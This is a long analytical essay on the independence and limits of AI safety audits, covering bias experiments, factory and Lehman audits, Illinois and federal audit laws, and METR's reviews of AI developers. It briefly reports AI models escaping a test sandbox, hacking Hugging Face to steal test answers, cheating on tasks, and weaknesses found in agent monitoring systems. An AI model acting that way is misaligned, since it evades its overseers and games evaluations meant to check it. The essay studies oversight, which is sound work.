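Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting cases with no clear answer under the rules. The researchers told half that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor, a statistically significant difference. The company's auditors also put more favourable values on the items in dispute, but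 not by a statistically significant amount.

An eight-point gap is modest, but the auditors had no real client to please and no fee at stake, only a few words about who had hired them. They were also on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. A real client might therefore have more influence, although real auditors also face lawsuits and inspections, which were absent here. Because the cases had no agreed answers, the experiment doesn't show which group judged better, and the investor's auditors may have been too strict.

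Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause, using members of the public instead of auditors. In the first, they put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent to advise each of them. All four read the same information. The agents first gave their clients an opinion on what the company was worth. Then they gave the researchers a private estimate, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Despite this incentive to be accurate, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

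The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for future business from their client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their client even though they gained nothing by it, which suggests that a flat fee may not be enough to make an auditor neutral. The type of pay may still matter, because the study had only about nine agents on each side under each type, too few to detect a moderate effect.

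The agents knew that their role might have influenced them but underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their private estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' value.

In the last experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted with them. The two sides' private estimates again differed ($16.5 million and $11.3 million), but closeness to the client had no significant effect. The researchers also let agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' value. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% had estimates that close.

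These agents are an imperfect stand-in for auditors, who are not supposed to be advocates. They more closely resemble a firm that first helps a developer argue that its model is safe and then audits the same developer. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents may have given their private estimates simply to be consistent with what they had already told their clients, but reply that working professionals would probably feel this pressure even more strongly. For example, an auditor that has signed three clean reports has a reason to stay consistent with them.

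If the bias is unconscious, larger penalties will have less effect than the q, V, p, D condition suggests. A penalty deters an auditor from hiding a finding that it recognises as serious, but has much less effect on one who sincerely thinks the finding is minor. Penalties are also distant and uncertain, while the auditor deals with the client every week. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that penalties were not the solution and that even slight ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

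AI safety audits will involve many ambiguous judgments. An auditor in Illinois must decide whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law and which departures from the developer's framework are material. Accountants have argued over materiality for decades and have many past cases to guide them, while the first AI auditors will have almost none.

### Evidence from factory audits

Laboratory experiments don't establish how much any of this matters in professional auditors' ordinary work. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines that question using the records of a large company that audits factories for Western brands and other buyers. Its auditors check whether suppliers follow the buyers' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits. The data cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

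Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary such as its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer than teams that didn't. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. They also adjusted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

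The result on payment is the stronger of the two. It held when the researchers excluded various groups of audits, such as each factory's first one. The effect of returning auditors became smaller and statistically insignificant in two of those checks. That effect could also be innocent, since an auditor who knows a factory may understand better which problems are trivial.

The payment effect could still have another cause, because nobody assigned the payer at random. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and managers told the researchers that the decision did not depend on a factory's record. But Short and colleagues accept that something they did not measure may have influenced both who paid and how many violations the auditors found. An experiment in Gujarat, India, gave stronger evidence because it randomly varied how auditors of polluting factories got their work and pay.

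The study counted violations without weighting them by severity, so the average reduction of 8%, or half a violation per audit, doesn't show which violations went unreported. The reduction may be small if auditors left out blocked aisles and missing first-aid kits, but it matters much more if they tend to leave out serious violations. The factories also had less power over their auditors than AI developers will have. The buyers usually decided which factories to audit and used the results for their own purposes, while a developer chooses its auditor and can replace it the following year.

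In the same data, teams with more training in audit skills found more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, which is more than the difference associated with who paid. The quality of an audit therefore depends on skill as well as incentives, and an audit firm can improve its training without a change in the law.

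### When reputation keeps auditors honest

The usual reply is that an auditor sells credibility. A report from a firm known for leniency is worth little to a client, so a sensible firm will not risk its reputation for one customer. On this view, D in the earlier condition is so large that softening hardly ever benefits the auditor. DeAngelo made this argument herself, reasoning that a big audit firm should be more independent than a small one because it has many more clients to lose if it is caught.

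*Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that financial auditors reported more strictly on larger clients, even though those clients pay them more. Among companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to give the larger ones a "going concern" report, which warns that a company might not survive. Larger clients also made less use of accruals, the accounting adjustments that give managers room to manipulate reported profits. The study's explanation is that a failure at a large client would do more harm to the auditor's reputation.

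A going-concern warning is a favourable case for the reputation argument, though. Within a year or so, everyone can see whether the company went bankrupt. The auditor's opinion is public, and investors who lost money have a reason to sue. Reputation works well as a check on auditors when mistakes come to light fairly soon, outsiders can trace them to the auditor, and the auditor has other profitable business that depends on being trusted.

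AI safety audits will often lack the first of these. A developer can skip a required test and suffer no visible harm for years, because catastrophes are rare even when precautions are poor. If one did happen, the public might have only a redacted report as evidence of what the auditor knew. In the invented example above, lowering the chance of exposure from 5% to 1% reduces the expected loss from $1.0 million to $0.2 million. Reporting the finding would then pay better than softening it only if the auditor stood to lose more than about $192 million. A small AI safety consultancy would not have that much at stake, though a global accounting firm might.

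An auditor can also exploit a good reputation. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency reports accurately until investors trust it and then collects fees for inflated ratings. The agency's past accuracy would then give investors false comfort.

An auditor's incentive to be strict depends largely on whose opinion of it affects its income. Insurers, large customers and government buyers could refuse reports from auditors they consider lax, which would give a developer that needs their business a reason to hire a strict firm. But if the developer needs only a signed report to satisfy the law, an auditor known for being strict could lose clients.

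## Scope and criteria: auditing a company against its own rules

A developer can get a clean report from a strict and honest auditor if the audit criteria are easy enough to meet. Under the Illinois Act and the federal FRONTIER bill, the developer sets many of those criteria, because the auditor checks whether the developer has followed a framework it wrote itself.

### Compliance and adequacy

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable. A developer may pass the audit but fail the assessment because its framework commits it to very little. It may also have good safeguards despite skipping a required test.

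In an invented example, two developers each release ten models in a year. The first has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons before release. It tests nine and runs out of time on the tenth. The second has promised "such testing as we consider appropriate" and tests three. A compliance auditor would have to report that the first developer broke its promise but might have nothing to report about the second. If a bad report can lead to a penalty, the first developer's lawyers may well advise it to copy the second's wording.

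Illinois slightly limits a company's freedom to write the rules it is audited against. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and incident response, so an auditor can report that a topic is missing. But the text from the Illinois General Assembly sets no minimum for most of them. The auditor must make recommendations about "ensuring compliance", which does not clearly require saying that a threshold is too lax.

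California's law has a similar weakness. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change the plan when necessary instead of violating it.

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs), wants outsiders to judge the products themselves. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), she argues that the state laws leave developers "grading their own homework" and that the government should decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER bill includes both kinds of check. According to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, large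 developers would need a compliance audit, while only "very large" ones would need an IVO to assess adequacy. Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practices as well as with the company's own policies. They also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the ones the company has selected.

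### What would count as a breach

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains both precise and discretionary wording. If a model reaches "Critical", the highest risk level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*).

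An auditor could check this promise against records. Minutes or emails would show when OpenAI decided that a model was Critical, and a dated document would show when it specified the new standards. If computing logs showed that training had continued between those dates, OpenAI would have broken its promise. On a literal reading, though, OpenAI could resume training once it had specified the standards, even if the safeguards were not in place.

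The definition of Critical leaves much more to judgement. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. To challenge OpenAI's classification, an auditor would need to know which flaws the model had exploited, how serious they were and how much help it had received. The auditor would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and whether an attack was entirely new.

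This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and then broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models were Critical, but he accepted that the wording was open to dispute, because "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

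OpenAI's precise promise to halt work on Critical models therefore depends on its discretion in classifying them. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had halted work on every model it classed as Critical could truthfully answer yes if OpenAI had never classed a model as Critical. A useful audit would also have to re-examine how OpenAI classified its models.

An earlier dispute was about what the framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as "High" risk in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, which the framework required at that level. If so, OpenAI had also broken California's law.

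OpenAI denied this. It told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

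OpenAI had given its reading of the rule in *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report it published with the model. The introduction says that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards", which a reader could easily take to include the disputed ones. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical essay, points to a later page where OpenAI acknowledges that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

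OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. An auditor could look for evidence in drafts and emails written before OpenAI knew how it would classify the model. Without them, the auditor would have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its rule meant.

### How a breach can drop out of the conclusion

An auditor who finds a departure from the framework still has to decide how much it matters. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations", but it defines neither term. It is also unclear whether a single material deviation rules out substantial compliance. An auditor might describe a serious deviation on page 30 and still write on page 1 that the developer had substantially complied.

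Financial auditors often begin with a number, such as 5% of profit, when deciding what is material. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. A developer that runs 39 of 40 required tests has missed only 2.5% of them, but that one might be the test for biological weapons. Small departures can also be material when taken together. An auditor who considers a dozen late tests one at a time may call each immaterial and never ask whether the testing programme is working.

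Professional standards would normally guide such decisions. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standards exist for auditing AI safety. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as "nascent", and warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Nothing yet specifies how many of a developer's tests an AI auditor should repeat, or what the auditor should do when an employee reports a problem, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both call it best practice.

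The developer can also change the rule. In Illinois it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, and the Act sets no standard for those reasons. A framework might require two weeks of outside testing before a release. The developer could cut this to two days on March 1, release a model on March 5 after two days of testing, and publish the change on March 31. The Act does not specify which version applied on March 5, and an auditor who used the new one would find no breach.

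Frameworks have to change as models and tests improve, and the public can at least see and criticise a published change. An audit report would be more useful if it gave the dates each version applied.

Having several of these uncertainties helps the developer, because it may need only one to be resolved in its favor. After a real breach, the auditor might have to decide whether the rule covered the model, which version was in force, whether the departure was material, and whether the developer had substantially complied anyway. If a fair auditor had a 30% chance of siding with the developer on each question, independently of the others, it would reach an adverse conclusion only 24% of the time. The 30% is invented, but similar figures would give similar results.

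### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Technical compliance can mislead even in financial auditing, which has far more detailed standards. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) described how Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, had made its debts look smaller than they were.

Banks often borrow cash for a few days by handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back, in a deal called a repo. An ordinary repo is a loan, so the bank keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the debt. In a deal it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. Because of the extra margin, it treated the deal as a sale under the accounting standard SFAS 140. It took the securities off its balance sheet, recorded no debt for the cash, and used the cash to pay off other debts. About a week later, after the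 reporting date, it borrowed money to buy the securities back.

Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to support treating these deals as sales. It relied instead on a London firm's opinion under English law, and its American businesses sent securities to its London arm to do the deals there.

The deals lowered Lehman's net leverage, roughly the ratio of a bank's assets to its shareholders' money. Investors and rating agencies watched this figure closely.

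| End of quarter | Securities moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Repo 105 cost Lehman more than an ordinary repo, and Valukas concluded that its purpose was to improve the reported figures. In an April 2008 email, Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president two months later, called it "another drug we r on".

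Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had known about the accounting policy for years. It checked whether the policy was consistent with SFAS 140, but not how much Lehman was moving or why. In November 2007 Lehman gave it a document showing $29.3 billion of these deals at the end of February 2007. William Schlich, the lead audit partner, did not know whether his firm had asked for more recent figures.

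Ernst & Young's working papers recorded Lehman's rule for reopening a closed balance sheet, which treated anything that moved net leverage by 0.1, typically $1.8 billion, as material. The Repo 105 deals of May 2008 came to 28 times that sum. Schlich would not tell Valukas whether the volume of Repo 105 was material. He said that the firm had no fixed rule for balance sheets and that materiality depended on the circumstances.

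On June 12, 2008, Schlich and a colleague interviewed Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive who had complained about the bank's accounts. According to the colleague's notes, Lee told them that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. Ernst & Young spoke to the audit committee of Lehman's board the next day and did not mention Lee's claim, although the committee's chair had asked for every allegation Lee made to be investigated. On July 10 the firm reported that it knew of no material changes the quarterly accounts needed. Schlich later said he did not recall Lee mentioning Repo 105.

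In a statement quoted in Accountancy Age's *E&Y "negligent" in Lehman audits, report claims*, Ernst & Young defended its work by saying that its last audit, for 2007, had found Lehman's accounts fairly presented under American accounting principles. Valukas noted that the firm might also argue that management was responsible for preparing the accounts.

Valukas did not decide whether the deals complied with SFAS 140, because accounts can follow a specific rule and still mislead. American courts have held that accounting principles also require the accounts as a whole to give an accurate picture. Valukas found enough evidence to support a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young, which is a much weaker conclusion than finding that the firm committed malpractice.

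In 2011 Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed most of the main claims in investors' class action against the firm. Accounting Today's *Judge dismisses claims against E&Y over Lehman audits* noted that the transactions had technically complied with accounting rules. But Kaplan let a claim about the July 2008 report proceed. He reasoned, in a passage reproduced by the accounting news site Going Concern, that if Lee had told the auditors about the $50 billion, they were arguably on notice that the balance sheet might not be a fair presentation.

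Ernst & Young agreed to pay $99 million to settle with the investors and, in 2015, $10 million to settle a lawsuit by the New York attorney general. The $109 million total was less than the $150 million in fees the firm had earned from Lehman between 2001 and 2008, according to Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with NY for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015).

An AI developer could similarly give a misleading picture. If its framework required safety tests before "deployment", it could let thousands of its own staff use an untested model for months and run the tests just before the public release. An auditor who only compared the written policy with the law might find nothing wrong, but would learn much more by asking how many people had used the model and why the tests came so late.

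In Illinois, the audit also covers the Act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could report that a developer had fully followed its framework and still misled the public. The ban is narrower than the accountants' requirement of a fair picture, because it applies only to what the developer says and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### The case for compliance audits

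Auditors can start checking compliance now, but much of the science needed to judge adequacy does not exist yet. Hadfield, who favours judging the products, acknowledges in her Washington Examiner article that researchers cannot say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised without settling that question.

King calls checking compliance "a much lighter lift". He compares it to a professor checking at a glance whether an essay addresses the question, which is much quicker than judging the argument. The comparison works for a promise to publish a document or hold a meeting, but not for most capability thresholds. An auditor deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would have needed much the same expertise as someone assessing whether the framework was adequate.

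Compliance audits can also limit the auditor's discretion. An auditor who decides whether a company is "safe enough" can easily favour a client or impose personal opinions on it, but has little room to do either when checking whether the company kept a promise to finish testing ten days before release. Precise criteria might also reduce unconscious bias, since the experiment in which auditors leaned towards whoever had supposedly hired them used accounting cases with no clear answer.

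Audits also make it riskier for a company to break its public promises. The Midas Project could cite a sentence in OpenAI's framework, but it could not inspect OpenAI's records, and the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. An auditor with access could have examined the safeguards and the autonomy tests and reported what it found. In Illinois, the attorney general could use such a finding to seek a penalty.

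The same threat gives companies a reason to make fewer precise promises. Nobody knows how strong this effect will be, because the mandatory audits have not begun and precise promises also help companies reassure customers. Under the FRONTIER bill, an IVO could judge a weakened framework inadequate, but only very large developers would need an IVO's assessment.

Even without a new law, an auditor could list the promises in a framework that are too vague to check and decline to give a conclusion on them, because accounting standards already rule out vague criteria. If only 15 of a developer's 40 promises were specific enough to audit, readers would see that number next to the clean result.

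## Access, evidence and the published report

An auditor that knows which promises it can check still needs records that show whether the developer kept them. The developer holds nearly all of those records and can influence what the auditor sees, what the auditor may keep and what the public reads.

### The first request and the kinds of evidence

An audit usually starts with a list of the documents the auditor wants. To write a good list, the auditor has to know what exists, so one of the first items should be an inventory of every model the developer trained or used during the year, including unreleased ones. The auditor can then compare the inventory with records kept for other purposes, such as computing bills and lists of staff permissions. If a large cluster of chips was in use for three months and no model in the inventory explains it, the auditor can ask what the cluster was running.

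Next, the auditor decides how to check each promise. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a filter will screen every conversation for requests about biological weapons. The table ranks six kinds of evidence about that promise from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the auditor would have | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Management's statement | A signed letter that the filter ran on every conversation | Anything managers do not know or would rather not mention |
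| Interview | An engineer's account of how the filter works and when it has failed | Forbidden topics, staff the auditor never meets, and problems an employee is afraid to raise |
| Supplied document | A design document or a dated test report | Whether staff followed the design, and documents the developer did not hand over |
| Sampled log | Records of the filter's decisions on a few hundred conversations | Rare failures, and conversations that never reached the log |
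| Re-run test | Results of the auditor's own requests to the filter | Past failures, and differences between the test setup and the live product |
| Unannounced check | The same test, on a day and a system that the auditor chose | Past failures, and anything the auditor did not think to try |

The order follows the accounting profession's rules of thumb, but it has exceptions. For example, an interview can be more useful than many documents if an engineer mentions a system missing from the inventory.

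A lapse at Anthropic shows why it matters which conversations an auditor checks. In May 2025 the company released its first models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. During those eleven months, a manager could have signed a letter in good faith saying the filters were on everywhere, and a sample of customers' conversations would probably have supported it. To find the gap, an auditor would have had to sample contractors' conversations too, or send a test request through a contractor's account.

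Weak evidence has some value. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered questions on an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. The answers could not rule out a mistake OpenAI had not noticed. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of the model cheating.

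Staff opinions deserve similar caution. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how employees used its models, and METR (2026) concluded that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR questioned the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

Direct tests can reveal problems that nobody at the company knows about. METR's *Updates* page describes a March 2026 test in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported a similar result after three weeks at OpenAI. An auditor who had read only the design documents would probably not have found flaws that the designers had missed.

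### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues built their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1: the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system.
- AAL-2: the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
- AAL-3: the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines a wider range of systems and internal processes.
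- AAL-4: the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusion.

In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They asked governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and early trials for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because neither level was yet technically or organizationally feasible.

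In the filter example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the filter in one product. An AAL-2 auditor would also ask who else uses the models and whether their conversations pass through the filter. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the logs were genuine and that the company was not secretly running another model. That is far harder, because the auditor would need a way to account for all the company's computing hardware.

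Current methods assume a fairly cooperative developer. After its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game them. A reader needs to know this before relying on a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level of assurance, which the Illinois Act does not require.

### Limits on what the auditor can see and keep

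In Illinois, a developer may restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying. An auditor without copies has to write the report from memory and brief notes, and cannot easily reread a document after finding something that contradicts it. The limits also make it harder for anyone else to check the audit. ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, requires auditors to keep records from which an experienced outsider could understand the work, but an outsider would learn little from a note such as "saw risk assessment, satisfactory".

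Developers have legitimate security reasons for such limits. A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without safeguards. A list of the questions about pathogens that a model answered too well might help someone build a weapon. Auditors can also leak information, and one that works for several developers is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

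Evaluators also restrict information among their own staff. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets while still giving the auditor some access to them. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that nobody outside the company may see. The developer could also store a sealed copy of everything the auditor read, so a later reviewer could examine the same evidence. The Illinois Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted report, but section 10(d) does not mention the evidence behind it.

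Security is a much weaker reason for letting the developer choose the sample. It may justify keeping a log on the developer's premises, but the auditor can pick the entries at random and read them there. Suppose a filter failed in 2% of conversations. A random sample of 60 would miss every failure about 30% of the time, and one of 150 about 5% of the time. If the developer picks the 150, the auditor cannot calculate the chance of a miss, because all the failures may be in the conversations the developer left out.

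Short time windows can also hide problems. If a safeguard was off for three weeks during a year, an auditor who reviews four weeks of that year has only about a one-in-seven chance of examining any of the days it was off. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered February 16 to March 16. METR printed those dates at the top, so readers can see that the study did not cover anything a company began using in April.

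Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to treat the conclusion as expired once those assumptions no longer hold.

### When the developer withholds evidence

Accountants call it a scope limitation when an auditor cannot get evidence it needs. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may still reach a clean conclusion if other procedures supply enough evidence. Otherwise, it has to consider what the missing evidence might have revealed.

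If the gap could hide a material problem in one part of the subject, the auditor qualifies the conclusion. For example, a developer with five models might refuse to show the safety logs for one of them. The auditor could write that the developer complied in all material respects "except for the possible effects" of whatever those logs contain. If the gap could hide problems serious and widespread enough to undermine the whole conclusion, the auditor issues a disclaimer, or withdraws where the law allows. An auditor who can see in advance that the contract's restrictions would force a disclaimer should turn the work down, unless the law requires the audit.

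Even if the developer has a good reason to withhold evidence, such as a log being too dangerous to show anyone, the auditor still doesn't know what that evidence contains.

If a developer in Illinois refuses to provide materials, the auditor could report the refusal as a material deviation instead of only qualifying its report. Section 10 of the text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the auditor checks compliance with that same section. But the auditor would have to be willing to accuse its own client of breaking the law, and the developer could reply that the materials were not necessary.

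A developer can often avoid having to refuse an auditor access by narrowing the audit in the contract. If the contract covers only released models, the auditor never asks for the logs of an unreleased one and can still sign a clean conclusion about the released models. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may accept work only if it has a "rational purpose", which should rule out the most artificial exclusions. In Illinois, the audit has to cover compliance with all of section 10, including the developer's commitments about internal use in its framework, so an audit limited to released models would probably not satisfy the law. A contract could still limit how deeply the auditor looks at internal use.

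The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept a public company's accounts if the auditor qualified its opinion because of a scope limitation, so the company has a strong reason to hand over the records. Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act has no equivalent rule. It requires the auditor to describe whether the developer "substantially complied", and it is unclear whether an auditor could report that it was unable to tell.

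### From the draft to the web page

Auditors commonly show the company a draft before they sign. The company's engineers can spot factual errors that an outsider would miss, but the company may also bargain over the wording. After two rounds of comments, "the developer did not run the test" can become "the developer could strengthen its testing", and readers see only the final version. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal opportunity to correct facts, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. One safeguard would be a published list of the changes the company requested and the ones the auditor accepted.

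Redaction normally comes after the auditor has signed the report. In Illinois, the developer decides what to remove, and the Act gives the auditor no role in checking those decisions. A passage about a security weakness can be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the company, so readers can't tell from its absence why it was removed.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted report and discussed the redactions. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests and surveys that the company had only summarised, but METR did not examine whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

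In the four-company study, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could be published, according to a METR post carried by backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR added a statement that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from that one sentence whether they are missing something that matters. An auditor in Illinois could write the same sentence if it saw the redactions before publication.

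### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR had far more access than most outside evaluators get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR's list of what it had access to, which thezvi reproduces, includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, AI spending and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis.

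The interviews followed an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The depth of access was probably close to AAL-2, though METR studied the pace of research and not Anthropic's safety practices as a whole.

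METR's estimate of a doubled pace applied to well-specified tasks and used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

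When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about that figure.

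According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

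METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the key evidence before publication. METR could publish its main conclusions. It had also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries METR's summary in German. METR used that right and added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

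Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing.

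His argument is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to any competitor. But outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped one. This matters more than usual because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed about it. Other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data. Outsiders could check the evidence without the full report being published. The blogger thezvi accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but thinks Congress should ask to see the full version.

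On the same day, November 5, METR published its review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was probably lower, but considered a speedup above 2 "plausible". METR calculated from the private report's data that one important indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times.

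The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, so an auditor who only checked whether it was false might have passed it. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". In Anthropic's defence, it believed the true figure was probably lower, and it gave METR the private version that made the comparison possible. The public report came out on August 14, and its readers waited almost twelve weeks to learn of the difference.

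### An invented audit in Illinois

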